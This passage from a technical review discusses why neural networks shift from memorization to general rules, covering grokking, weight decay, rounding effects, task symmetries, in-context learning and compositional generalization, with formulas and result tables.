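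If both circuits give identical scores on the training questions, the data loss depends only on the sum of their strengths. Training can then move strength from one to the other without affecting the data loss, so the penalty alone determines the best split. Varma and colleagues proved that for $\kappa < 2$ it is

$$w_i \propto P_i^{-2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}$$

For $\kappa \ge 2$, all the strength goes to the cheapest circuit.

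As an illustration, take the values from their simulation, in which the rule costs 1, memorization costs 2 and $\kappa$ is 1.2. The exponent is then −3, so the rule should be eight times as strong as memorization. If the strengths must add up to 9, some possible splits have these penalties:

| Strength of the rule | Strength of memorization | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 155.8 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 61.3 |
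| 8 | 1 | 36.0 |
| 9 | 0 | 38.9 |

On a held-out question, the rule now supports the right answer with strength 8 and memorization supports a wrong answer with strength 1, so the network answers correctly. If the two costs were swapped, the strengths would swap too, and the network would answer incorrectly.

These numbers come from a simulation, not a trained network. The simulation's circuits are ready-made tables that training can only strengthen or weaken, whereas a real network has to build its circuits first. The theorem therefore identifies the best endpoint for training but doesn't prove that training will reach it.

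### The critical number of examples

The size of the training set determines which circuit can produce the same scores with smaller parameters. The rule already gives the right answer to a new training question, so its parameters don't have to grow. The memorizing circuit has to change for nearly every new question, and so needs larger parameters to keep its scores as high as before. With only a handful of questions, the memorizing circuit probably needs smaller parameters than the rule. Varma and colleagues use "critical dataset size" for the number of training questions at which both circuits need parameters of the same size.

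In experiments on addition modulo 113, as the training set grew, networks that could only memorize because their training answers were random needed larger parameters to reach the same scores, while networks that used the rotation algorithm did not. The parameter size needed also varied a good deal from one random start to the next.

The theory predicts that a network should lose a rule it has already found if training continues on too few examples. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 questions and then continued on small subsets. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other questions fell from 100 percent to nearly zero, even though accuracy on the subset stayed perfect and nothing in it contradicted the rule. They call this *ungrokking*. The drop came at almost the same subset size whatever the strength of the weight decay. The theory predicts this too, because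 stronger weight decay increases the penalty on the rule and on the memorized solution by the same factor.

Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally strong. Varma and colleagues ran 200 networks with 1,500 to 2,050 training questions, and at least six of them ended with middling accuracy on the held-out questions. One stopped at 83 percent. Another network, with 1,532 questions, stayed at about 55 percent for ten million passes through the data before reaching 100 percent.

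Freeborn argues that patchworks persist because they are stable once the network gets the training answers right. Ungrokking complicates this explanation, because the rule was no more stable than the patchwork in these experiments. Both gave perfect training answers, and the number of training examples determined which one the network kept.

The critical size for a given task varies with what the network has already learned. Networks that started from scratch reached about 70 percent accuracy with roughly 2,000 questions, while networks that had first learned the rule kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues call the critical size an oversimplified concept because the outcome also depends on which circuits the network has already built.

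### Grokking without weight decay

The first report of grokking contradicts Freeborn's claim that a network without weight decay would stay in memorization indefinitely. Power and colleagues trained a network on division for a million steps without weight decay, to show how late generalization can begin, and it did eventually generalize. Varma and colleagues acknowledge such cases and call their explanation incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent favors efficient circuits even without an explicit penalty, though less strongly than with one.

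Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, gave an explanation that doesn't involve weight decay at all. Early in training, a network may be able to fit its examples with very small changes to its parameters. Its output is then approximately

$$f(w, x) \approx f(w_0, x) + \nabla_w f(w_0, x)\cdot(w - w_0)$$

where $w_0$ is the list of starting parameters and $\nabla_w f$ records how the output responds to a small change in each. In this "lazy" phase, the network only reweights features that it had by chance at the start. If those features suit the task badly, it can fit the training examples but not the held-out ones. The remaining training error continues to change the parameters, and eventually the features themselves change. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues call this the "rich" phase, and in their account grokking is the delay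 before it takes effect.

To test this, they multiplied the network's output by a constant. With a large constant, tiny parameter changes are enough to fit the data, so the network stays lazy for longer. Increasing the constant lengthened the delay, and decreasing it could eliminate the delay. Decreasing it also made grokking gradually disappear in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had analyzed. Two of their experiments directly contradict Freeborn. One network grokked modular arithmetic without weight decay, and another grokked a polynomial task with plain gradient descent alone. The parameter norm grew in both.

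*Omnigrok* (2022) attributed grokking to the size of the weights, because solutions that fit only the training data are found mostly at large parameter norms. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues reinterpret this finding, arguing that large starting weights delay generalization by making a network lazy, and that other ways of making it lazy have the same effect.

### When the computer rounds the error to zero

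Both counterexamples used squared error as the loss, but most classifiers use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer. With cross-entropy, small networks often fail to grok without weight decay. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues traced many of these failures to rounding in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025).

A classifier turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Suppose the right answer has a score of 9 and two wrong answers have scores of −9. The exponentials of the two wrong scores add up to about 0.00000003 times the exponential of the right one. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds 1.00000003 to 1, so the right answer gets a computed probability of exactly 1. The computed loss is then zero, and the right answer stops receiving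 any correction. Prieto and colleagues call this *softmax collapse*.

Scores become this large because, once a network gets every training answer right, the easiest way to lower the loss is to scale up all the scores, which changes none of its answers. Weight decay limits this scaling, so part of its benefit may come from keeping the scores within a range the computer can handle.

Prieto and colleagues trained a network without weight decay on 40 percent of the questions in addition modulo 113. With the ordinary loss, held-out accuracy stayed at chance. When they replaced softmax with a function that grows much more slowly, the same network grokked while its parameter norm rose substantially. With a somewhat larger training set, using 64-bit numbers let the ordinary network improve for longer before it stopped. When they removed the part of each update that only scaled the output scores,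 the network generalized quickly without memorizing first.

Replacing softmax also changes what the network is trained to do, which makes the effect of rounding harder to isolate. In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) kept the same loss but rewrote the calculation so that rounding doesn't erase the small terms. They trained networks without weight decay to compute $a^2+b^2$ modulo 97. The standard and corrected versions performed alike up to 61 percent held-out accuracy. Then the standard version's scores reached the rounding limit, and its accuracy fell to 23 percent while the corrected version's rose to 85 percent.

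The drop comes from how rounding interacts with Adam, a common training method that divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. When nearly all gradients vanish, this recent size shrinks, so if a few gradients then return, Adam divides them by a tiny number and makes a huge jump. Barron and colleagues found that in networks without weight decay, the effect of these jumps depends on whether the network rescales its internal values just before the output. If it does, the jumps can help, because the larger weights then act like a lower learning rate. If it doesn't, a single jump can wipe out most of the network's progress.

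Freeborn's prediction thus comes true in some standard setups, but for a different reason. The loss still has a nonzero gradient, but the computer rounds it to zero.

### Learning from a network that already knows

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, got networks to generalize without weight decay from very few examples. They first trained a teacher network on addition and subtraction modulo 113 until it grokked. Then they trained a student on the same operations modulo 107, using 20 percent of the possible questions. The student had to match the teacher's output probabilities as well as the right answers, a method called distillation. It generalized while its parameter norm kept growing. Students without a teacher failed to generalize, with or without weight decay.

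This confirms that smaller weights aren't required, but it provides little evidence about whether a network without a teacher would move beyond memorization, because the teacher supplied information about the operation that the training questions did not.

Singh and colleagues also say that grokking from 20 percent of the questions is impossible without a teacher. This goes beyond their evidence, because they stopped training after 30,000 iterations. Varma and colleagues trained a network on 1,532 questions, 12 percent of its table, and it reached 100 percent accuracy after about 18 million passes. The 20 percent threshold is more likely a limit on what a network can learn in the time allowed.

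### Where weight decay decides the outcome

Other recent experiments make weight decay look almost necessary. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained two kinds of network on 20 percent of the questions in addition modulo 97, for up to 400,000 steps. One was a simple layered network trained by gradient descent with momentum, and the other was a transformer trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay built in. Their weight decay values aren't directly comparable, because the two training methods size their updates differently. The delay is the number of steps between fitting the training questions and reaching 99 percent accuracy on the rest.

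| Network | Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered | 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | none within the limit |
| Layered | 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 |
| Layered | 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 |
| Layered | 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 |
| Layered | 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 |
| Layered | 0.002 | 0 of 3 | could not fit the training data |
| Transformer | 0.01 | 0 of 3 | none within the limit |
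| Transformer | 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 202,667 |
| Transformer | 1 | 3 of 3 | 44,000 |
| Transformer | 5 | 3 of 3 | 24,000 |

Manir and Rupa describe a narrow range of weight decay in which grokking occurs. This fits the upper end of the layered network's range, since doubling the best value prevented the network from learning even the training questions. The transformer's range was much wider, and they found no upper limit to it. The transformer's best value is also uncertain, because the average delay across five random starts was 50,800 steps at a weight decay of 1 and also at 5.

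Networks with low weight decay may have failed to grok in this study only because training ended too soon. For the layered network, five times as much weight decay cut the delay by a factor of 4.9, and a further doubling cut it by a factor of 1.8, so the delay was roughly inversely proportional to the weight decay. If that relationship holds at lower values, the network with a weight decay of 0.00001 would need more than two million steps, over five times the limit.

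Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, covered more combinations of settings. The study varied network width, the share of the table used for training, learning rate and weight decay across 384 setups, half on addition modulo 113 and half on division modulo 97. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 reached 95 percent held-out accuracy within 150,000 steps. For those, the number of steps roughly followed

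$$T \propto H^{-0.27}\, D^{-2.04}\, \eta^{-0.50}\, \lambda^{-0.64}$$

where $H$ is the width, $D$ the share of the table, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay. Doubling the training data made generalization about four times as fast. Doubling the weight decay made it about 1.6 times as fast, and doubling the width only 1.2 times. The formula accounts for 73 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time.

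Nearly every network grokked at a weight decay of 1 or more, and a little under 60 percent did at 0.1. Kataria conjectures that there is a real boundary near 1, below which memorization is stable however long training lasts. The results don't establish this, since more than half of the networks at 0.1 still generalized. By Kataria's formula, cutting the weight decay from 1 to 0.1 makes generalization take 4.4 times as long, so a network that needed more than about 34,000 steps at 1 would miss the 150,000-step limit at 0.1. The time limit could therefore explain at least part of the boundary. The sweep included no runs with zero weight decay to settle the matter.

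### The error that weight decay leaves behind

Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, give a mathematical reason for the inverse relationship. They connect weight decay to the lazy and rich phases, starting from the fact that a network with weight decay never fits its training data exactly, because the penalty keeps pulling its outputs slightly away from their targets.

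They divide the target outputs into patterns, which for modular addition are waves. In the lazy phase, the share of pattern $j$ that remains as error is

$$\frac{D\lambda}{\Lambda_j + D\lambda}$$

In this formula, $\lambda$ is the weight decay (suitably scaled), $D$ is the power by which the output grows when all the parameters grow by the same factor, and $\Lambda_j$ measures how strongly small parameter changes can move the output along the pattern. If $D = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, a pattern with $\Lambda_j = 2$ keeps about 1 percent of its error, while one with $\Lambda_j = 0.02$ keeps 50 percent. The patterns that the current features represent worst keep the largest share of their error, and this error continues to change the features even after the network gets every training answer right.

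The theory predicts that the delay is inversely proportional to the product of the learning rate and the weight decay. It also predicts that if weight decay is too strong, the features can't develop enough to support the rule, and that if it is stronger still, the network can't fit the training data. Pracher and colleagues trained layered networks on a grid of 7,560 settings and found each outcome in the predicted region of the grid, with the predicted timing. Transformers trained on a smaller grid gave similar results, although they don't satisfy the theory's assumptions.

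Pracher and colleagues acknowledge that the timing alone doesn't prove the explanation, because simple linear models whose features never change can show the same inverse relationship. The better evidence is that periodic structure kept developing inside their networks long after training accuracy had stopped rising. The theory also assumes squared loss, and that error in a pattern makes the network more responsive to that pattern. Kataria's fitted exponents, −0.50 for learning rate and −0.64 for weight decay, are well short of the predicted −1. One possible reason is that Kataria counted all training steps and included networks trained on nearly the whole table, many of which probably had little delay.

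### Slow or never

Most of the apparent conflict comes from differences in setup. The studies that make weight decay look essential used cross-entropy, fixed time limits and, in Manir and Rupa's case, small training sets. Several studies that trained without it used squared loss, corrected the rounding problem, or waited much longer.

Taken literally, an inverse relationship would still make the delay infinite at zero weight decay, which would support Freeborn. But Varma and colleagues' suggestion that several pressures add up avoids this. The delay might then be roughly

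$$T \approx \frac{C}{\lambda + \lambda_0}$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\lambda_0$ stands for everything else that favors the rule. When weight decay is strong, $\lambda_0$ hardly matters. When it is zero, the delay is long but finite. Nobody has tested this formula, but it fits the general pattern of the results better than a sharp division between networks that can and can't escape memorization.

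A falling parameter norm seems to be a side effect of weight decay. Five of Manir and Rupa's networks generalized when the typical parameter had shrunk to about 0.022, and Manir and Rupa propose a threshold that depends on the network's width. In 14 runs that Kataria tracked, the norm at generalization was typically 42 percent of the norm at memorization. But all of these networks were trained with weight decay. Prieto, Singh and their colleagues trained networks without it, and the norm grew in the ones that generalized. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) also calls the causal link between parameter norm and delayed generalization unclear.

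A network can also keep learning after its training loss has leveled off. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained 20 small networks on addition modulo 31, using weight decay and a training method that takes steps of a fixed length, however small the gradient. Between steps 4,500 and 12,000, every network had perfect training accuracy and its training loss varied by less than 8 percent, while held-out accuracy rose from zero to above 90 percent.

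They also checked when the internal features became useful by fitting a separate output layer to them, using only the training questions. This layer reached 90 percent held-out accuracy more than 3,000 steps before the network did. So the features could already support the rule while the network's answers still looked memorized.

### Rewarding regular activity

Weight decay favors the rule only indirectly, through the size of the parameters. Sheppard and colleagues tried to reward well-organized internal activity directly. Their *unified factored organizer* is an autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct the main network's activity. The main network is trained both to answer correctly and to make its activity easy to reconstruct. Regular patterns are easier to reconstruct, so the second objective should favor them. The idea came from the tidy internal patterns of Picbreeder's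 networks.

On division modulo 97, Sheppard and colleagues saw faint versions of the final regular patterns inside a network long before its held-out accuracy rose. An organizer that learns these patterns as they appear might strengthen them early.

When both networks had weight decay, the best version of the organizer cut the median number of training steps needed to reach 99 percent held-out accuracy by a factor of about 12 across eight random starts. A typical network with weight decay alone took about 79,000 steps. When neither network had weight decay, the organizer cut the number of steps by a factor of more than 100. Rewarding regularity can therefore do much of what weight decay does, and it shortens training further when weight decay is already present.

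The comparison counts only the transformer's steps and leaves out the computing time used to train the organizer, so the total saving in computing time is smaller than the saving in steps. Modular division is also a favorable test because its rule is very regular and the data contain no misleading cue. Classifying the pictures of stars and moons by position is regular too, and an organizer might make a network learn that shortcut even faster.

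### What the transition requires

No particular kind of pressure has proved necessary for grokking. Networks have grokked without weight decay, without a shrinking norm, without a teacher and without an organizer. They need updates that still carry information after the training answers are right, so rounding can stop grokking completely. They also need enough information about the rule, either from the examples or from a teacher. A bias toward the rule over other solutions that fit equally well may also be necessary, but it is hard to remove in experiments because every training method favors some solutions over others.

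Weight decay comes closest to being sufficient. On standard modular arithmetic, it nearly always works if the penalty is moderate and the network has enough data and training time. It isn't sufficient in general, since a network can lose a rule it has already learned if it has too few examples, and too strong a penalty prevents it from learning anything. Weight decay also fails on some operations. Power and colleagues couldn't get networks to generalize on $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97 within their time limit, even when training on 95 percent of the table.

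Extra data, a smaller output scale, more precise arithmetic and an organizer all help, and under some conditions they determine whether the network learns the rule within a realistic time. But each can favor the rule only if the rule is easier to strengthen or maintain than the memorized solution, which depends on the subject and the examples drawn from it.

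## What must the domain and the training data be like?

A network can learn a general rule only if the domain has one, which is why networks can only memorize images with random labels. Even when the rule is a short formula, a network may fail to learn it. In Power and colleagues' experiments with arithmetic modulo 97, networks generalized on addition, division and $x^2+y^2$, but not on $x^3+xy^2+y$.

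### Addition in disguise

Several of the operations that the networks learned are addition with relabeled numbers. Multiplication is the simplest example. Modulo 7, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. We can multiply 2 by 6 by adding their exponents, 2 and 3. The fifth power of 3 is 5, which is also the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. Power and colleagues point out that multiplication of the nonzero numbers modulo 97 is indistinguishable from addition modulo 96 for the network, because it receives numbers as unrelated symbols. The sum $x^2+y^2$ is also addition, once the network has looked up the two squares.

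No relabeling turns $x^3+xy^2+y$ into a single addition modulo 97. When $x$ is 0, the answer is $y$, so the 97 values of $y$ would have to produce 97 different sums, each with its own answer. Different values of $y$ would then also have to give different answers when $x$ is 1, but $y=0$ and $y=96$ both give 1.

That may help explain the failure, but a domain doesn't need a single uniform operation. The networks also learned a rule that divides $x$ by $y$ when $y$ is odd and subtracts $y$ from $x$ when $y$ is even. The two halves are unrelated, so a network that learns the rule has to treat $x$ in two different ways.

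Power and colleagues also noticed that operations in which order doesn't matter, such as $x+y$, tended to need less training data than closely related operations in which it does, such as $x-y$. They suspect this is partly because a transformer can easily ignore the order of its inputs.

### Answers that must agree with each other

Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, propose that networks generalize when they acquire the symmetries of their task. They use "symmetry" broadly, for relations that must hold among the answers to different questions. They trained one-layer transformers on three kinds of task:

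- **Modular arithmetic.** The networks learned six operations modulo 113 from 30 percent of the questions. For addition, the relations are commutativity, $a+b=b+a$, and associativity, $(a+b)+c=a+(b+c)$. The other operations have adapted versions.
- **Graph distances.** A graph is a set of points with links between some of them. The network had to give the number of links on the shortest route between two points, after training on 80 percent of the pairs. The six graphs included a ring of 64 points and a seven-dimensional cube. If $b$ lies on a shortest route from $a$ to $c$, the distances from $a$ to $b$ and from $b$ to $c$ must add up to the distance from $a$ to $c$.
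- **Comparisons.** The network judged statements such as "John is older than Mary" without ever receiving anyone's age. It trained on 20 percent of the data. The relation is transitivity: if $a$ is less than $b$ and $b$ is less than $c$, then $a$ is less than $c$.

Hwang and Park measured how far a network's own predictions violated these relations. For commutativity, they took the probabilities $p$ that the network gave to each answer for $a+b$, and the probabilities $q$ that it gave for $b+a$, and computed

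$$D(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \left(p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i} + q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}\right)$$

This is zero when the two predictions are identical and grows as they diverge. For distances, they combined the predictions for the two parts of a route and compared the result with the direct prediction for the whole. For comparisons, they required the log odds to add. If a network gives odds of 3 to 1 that $a$ exceeds $b$, and 3 to 1 that $b$ exceeds $c$, it should give 9 to 1 that $a$ exceeds $c$. Transitivity requires only that the network judge $a$ more likely than not to exceed $c$.

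In all three families, the networks first memorized their training examples. Then the violations fell and held-out accuracy rose to 100 percent, and finally the embeddings formed a regular shape, such as a circle for addition or a grid for comparisons. Across 20 runs per task, Hwang and Park found that runs generalized if their violations were below a certain threshold and failed to if they were above it, with some overlap near the boundary. They call the threshold a predictor, but in their appendix they sort the runs by whether each had already reached perfect accuracy when the violations were measured, so the result shows only that low violations accompany generalization.

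They also trained a simple layered network without weight decay on 80 percent of the modular addition questions. It reached perfect held-out accuracy, which adds to the evidence that weight decay isn't necessary, though 80 percent is a large share to train on.

To test for causation, they added a term to the ordinary loss that penalized violations of the relations. The networks needed fewer steps to generalize in all three families, and in the setup without weight decay the penalty made generalization up to 100 times as fast. Penalties that favored simple, low-dimensional embeddings helped less. GrokFast, a method that amplifies the slowly changing part of the gradient, sped up generalization on some tasks and delayed it on others.

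### Is symmetry a cause or a description?

For modular addition, the relations and the training answers together nearly amount to the rule. Suppose the training set contains 3 + 4 = 7, 4 + 5 = 9 and 7 + 5 = 12. Associativity then determines the answer to the held-out question 3 + 9, because 3 + 9 = 3 + (4 + 5) = (3 + 4) + 5 = 7 + 5 = 12. If 30 percent of the questions are in the training set, the probability that it contains any three given facts is 0.027. Each held-out question can be split in about 111 useful ways, so on average three splits use only facts from the training set, and about 95 percent of held-out questions have at least one such split. A network that fits its training data and respects associativity can therefore get few held-out questions wrong. Saying that it generalized because it became associative explains only slightly more than saying that it generalized because it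 learned addition.

The same arithmetic may partly explain why small training sets slow networks down. When the training set contains 12 percent of the questions, fewer than a fifth of the held-out answers follow from three training facts, and the rest need longer chains of facts.

No experiment could remove the symmetry and keep the generalization, because a network that is confidently right about every question automatically satisfies all the relations. The penalty experiments don't settle the matter either. The penalty gives the network information about the rule that isn't in the training answers, much as a trained teacher network does. The experiments are good evidence that this information helps, but networks without the penalty may learn the rule in another way.

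The hard polynomial is a better test of whether symmetry in a task is enough. Negating both $x$ and $y$ in $x^3+xy^2+y$ negates the answer. With 95 percent of the table in training, a network that used only this symmetry could have answered about 95 percent of the held-out questions, yet Power and colleagues found only memorization. A task can therefore have a useful symmetry that a network doesn't learn, at least in 100,000 steps. Hwang and Park didn't test such a case. All six of their arithmetic operations reduce to one addition, subtraction or multiplication with relabeled numbers (for instance, $x+xy+y$ is $(x+1)(y+1)-1$).

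The order of their stages also depends on how they are measured. Hwang and Park see the circle form after generalization, while Nanda and colleagues found a network relying on its circles well before its held-out accuracy rose. Hwang and Park looked for a visible shape in the main directions of the embeddings, and they say this shape usually appears only after the number of dimensions has dropped. A Fourier transform can detect the circle's underlying waves earlier.

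Their account is more useful as a diagnostic. We can check whether a network gives the same answer to $a+b$ and $b+a$ without knowing the correct answer, and the same kind of check can be used on tasks for which nobody has worked out the network's algorithm.

### How many different tasks?

Language models can often pick up a new task from a few examples in their input, without changing their parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it raises the question of whether a model has learned to learn or is only recognizing tasks from its training. Raventós, Paul and colleagues studied this question in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), using a task simple enough that the best possible answers are known.

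Each of their tasks was a hidden list $w$ of eight numbers. The transformer received up to 16 examples, each consisting of an input $x$ and a noisy value of $w \cdot x$, and had to predict the value for the next input. During training, $w$ always came from a fixed set of $M$ lists. Two strategies are then optimal for different purposes. The memorizing strategy stores all $M$ lists and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples:

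$$\hat{w} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w_i, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\text{squared error of } w_i}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The general strategy, ridge regression, calculates $w$ from the examples and works for any list:

$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

In this formula, $X$ holds the example inputs and $y$ their values. The memorizing strategy does better on the training tasks because it uses the fact that only $M$ lists ever occur, but it fails on new tasks.

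With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorizing strategy, and as the number of tasks grew, it moved toward ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more examples of the same tasks made the transformer worse on new tasks. Above it, they brought the transformer closer to ridge regression, although memorizing would have given a lower training loss. Doubling the length of the lists only doubled the threshold, even though the space of possible lists grows exponentially with their length.

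Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explained this behavior as a trade between fit and complexity. They treated a transformer's predictions as a weighted average of the two strategies. The logarithm of the odds in favor of memorizing is

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \left(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\right)\log 2$$

Here $N$ is the number of training steps, and $\Delta L$ is how much better the memorizing strategy predicts the training data than the general strategy does. $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the complexities of the memorizing and general strategies, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimated by compressing the code and data each one needs. $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants fitted to the transformer's behavior. Adding tasks makes the memorizing strategy more complex, because it has to store them all, while longer training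 gives more weight to its better fit.

The formula used three fitted constants for 11 training runs and predicted the transformers' outputs very closely. In regression, it explained 97 percent of the variation on average, and it did about as well in a task about drawing balls from urns. The formula describes only outputs, and Wurgaft and colleagues chose tasks in which two strategies account for nearly all of the transformers' behavior.

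In these experiments the network often learns the rule first and later replaces it with memorization, the reverse of grokking. This happens because the table of known lists fits the regression training data better than the rule does, so a network that trains long enough can improve its fit by switching to the table. In modular addition, the rule fits the training answers as well as a table does.

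The two groups disagree about whether enough diversity permanently prevents the drift toward memorization. Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller transformer for two million steps and saw no such drift above its diversity threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift even at high diversity, but in the urn task. In their formula, the time until memorization takes over grows faster than the number of tasks, and it could become infinite if the two strategies make nearly the same predictions on the training data. The disagreement may make no difference at practical training lengths.

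### When seen combinations determine unseen ones

Many domains are made of parts that recombine, such as words in sentences, or colors and shapes in pictures. Nobody can collect every combination, so the training data must contain enough information to determine the correct outputs for the missing ones.

Suppose a café sells each sandwich with a soup and lists only the totals. Ham with tomato soup costs 8, and tuna with lentil soup costs 10. Every item appears on the list, but these totals don't determine the price of ham with lentil soup, because lentil soup could cost 3 and tuna 7, or both could cost 5. If the café adds ham with lentil soup at 9, tuna with tomato soup must also cost 9. With ten sandwiches and ten soups, 19 well-chosen totals determine all 100.

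*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) studies two such conditions. *Compositional support* means that every part appears somewhere in training. *Connected support* means that no group of parts appears only in isolation from the rest, as tuna and lentil soup did at first. Schug and colleagues had already shown that connected support is necessary for one special kind of network. Redhardt and colleagues extended the result to any learner by constructing different rules that produce identical training data when the support is disconnected.

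They then trained ordinary layered networks on tasks that each combined three of 16 possible parts. Violating either condition hurt performance on unseen combinations. Having a few very common parts did no harm, but having a few very rare ones did, perhaps because a network can memorize the few cases in which a rare part appears.

The café example relies on the total being the sum of the item prices. As *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) points out, a model that only adds up one value per part can't learn rules in which the parts interact. Take the rule "answer yes if the two colors match". Red-red and blue-blue would need high totals, while red-blue and blue-red would need low ones. But each pair of combinations uses the same four values, so both pairs must have the same combined total. For rules like this, 19 combinations out of 100 may be far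 too few.

Even when the combinations seen in training determine the rest, a network may not infer them. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image classifiers to name two properties of a picture, such as color and shape, and left some combinations out of the training data. They proved that if a network represents each picture as a sum of vectors, one for each property, and the vectors are sufficiently independent, then training on two combinations for each value of a property is enough to get all the others right. But their networks developed strongly additive representations only when trained on more than about 75 percent of the combinations. Those networks exceeded 90 percent accuracy on unseen combinations on most datasets.

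Uselis and colleagues also quadrupled the number of training images without adding combinations, and accuracy on unseen combinations still fell by 60 to 80 percent. But each value appeared in only one combination, so every picture of a given color had the same shape. As with position and category in the pictures of stars and moons, more pictures could not separate the two properties. Their test with two combinations for each of three values is stronger evidence, because color no longer determined shape and accuracy still fell by 27 to 95 percent.

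A larger vocabulary can help even when the network trains on the same share of the possible combinations. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), simulated robots trained on a third of the possible commands, each made of a verb, an adjective and a noun. They carried out 85.1 percent of the unseen commands when there were 180 possible commands, but only 29 percent when there were 48. The smaller vocabulary also meant fewer training commands, about 16 instead of 60, so the experiment doesn't show whether the larger vocabulary or the additional training commands made the difference.

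### More data or more parameters?

Freeborn claims that adding parameters alone will not fix fragmentation. The experiments by Redhardt and colleagues test this fairly directly, because they varied the data and network size separately.

More training data helped when it covered more combinations, and the number of combinations a network needed to see grew more slowly than the number possible. Larger networks also did better on the same training data, as long as it covered enough combinations. Redhardt and colleagues offer a reason. They proved that the number of units a network needs to approximate the general solution grows only in proportion to the number of parts, whereas the number needed to memorize every combination grows exponentially, so in a large domain the rule needs far fewer units.

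So adding parameters can make a network succeed on new combinations where a smaller one failed, which counts against the strongest reading of Freeborn's claim. It can't help when the support is disconnected, because several rules then fit the data equally well and extra parameters add no information about which is right.

In other settings, making a network larger favors memorization over learning the rule. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider transformers memorized more, and in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, making a small transformer larger raised the number of tasks it needed before it generalized. This is probably because memorizing predicted the training data in those experiments better than the general method did, and a larger network had more capacity to memorize. In Redhardt and colleagues' tasks, the rule already fits the training data, so memorizing has no such advantage.

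Evidence from language is older and mixed. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) reports a 2022 study in which Qiu and colleagues tested language models on translating new kinds of sentences into formal queries. After fine-tuning on the task, larger models did no better than smaller ones, or did worse. When the models instead worked from examples in their input, larger models did better than smaller ones, but not as well as smaller fine-tuned models.

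Freeborn's claim is about a unified mechanism, which success on new combinations doesn't establish. Redhardt and colleagues provide some evidence on this by showing that a simple linear probe could identify the parts of the current task from the internal states of networks that generalized, but often could not for networks that failed. A probe can't show that the networks used this information, however, so the results support a narrower version of his claim, that network size doesn't replace coverage and that nobody has yet shown that size produces a unified mechanism.

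### Rules with exceptions

Some domains have a rule with exceptions. Most English verbs form the past tense with "-ed", but a few hundred, such as "go" and "sing", do not. The shortest full description of such a domain is the rule plus a list of exceptions, so a learner that memorized nothing would get the exceptions wrong.

In 2020 the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued that this situation is common, because natural data often have a long tail of rare cases. If 10,000 training pictures come from a world with 1,000 rare kinds of animal, each making up one picture in 10,000, about 368 of these kinds will appear exactly once in training. A learner that dismisses single examples as noise will tend to misclassify those kinds, which together make up 3.7 percent of all future pictures. It can do better only by storing the single examples, since it has no others of those kinds to learn from.

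A network can store special cases and still learn the rule. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) describes work by Xu and colleagues, who trained networks to classify points from four clusters after deliberately flipping some of the training labels. The networks first fitted every label, including the false ones, and did little better than chance on new points. Later they classified new points almost perfectly and still reproduced the false labels.

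Those stored labels were errors and don't help with any future case, while Feldman's rare animals are real. A single odd example looks the same whether it is an error or a real exception, and whether memorizing it is correct depends on the domain. This complicates any scale of understanding that puts memorization at the bottom, because fully understanding a domain with real exceptions includes knowing some isolated facts.

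### The order of the examples

Training data can also contain both the rule and its exceptions without the learner acquiring both. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 207 people to sort pictures of bugs into good and bad. The eight bugs differed in wings, antennae and body pattern, each of which had two versions. One feature gave the right answer for six bugs, and the other two bugs were exceptions.

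Everyone had 240 trials with feedback. One group saw the bugs in random order. For a second group, the share of exceptions rose gradually from zero to half, and for a third it fell from half to zero. All groups saw each bug equally often overall. The researchers then trained 207 small networks, each on the exact sequence of trials that one person had seen. They classified the strategy of each person and each network in a final test:

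| Learner and strategy | Exceptions increase | Random order | Exceptions decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, rule and exceptions | 65.3% | 44.4% | 19.4% |
| People, rule only | 22.2% | 30.2% | 56.9% |
| Networks, rule and exceptions | 51.4% | 41.3% | 29.2% |
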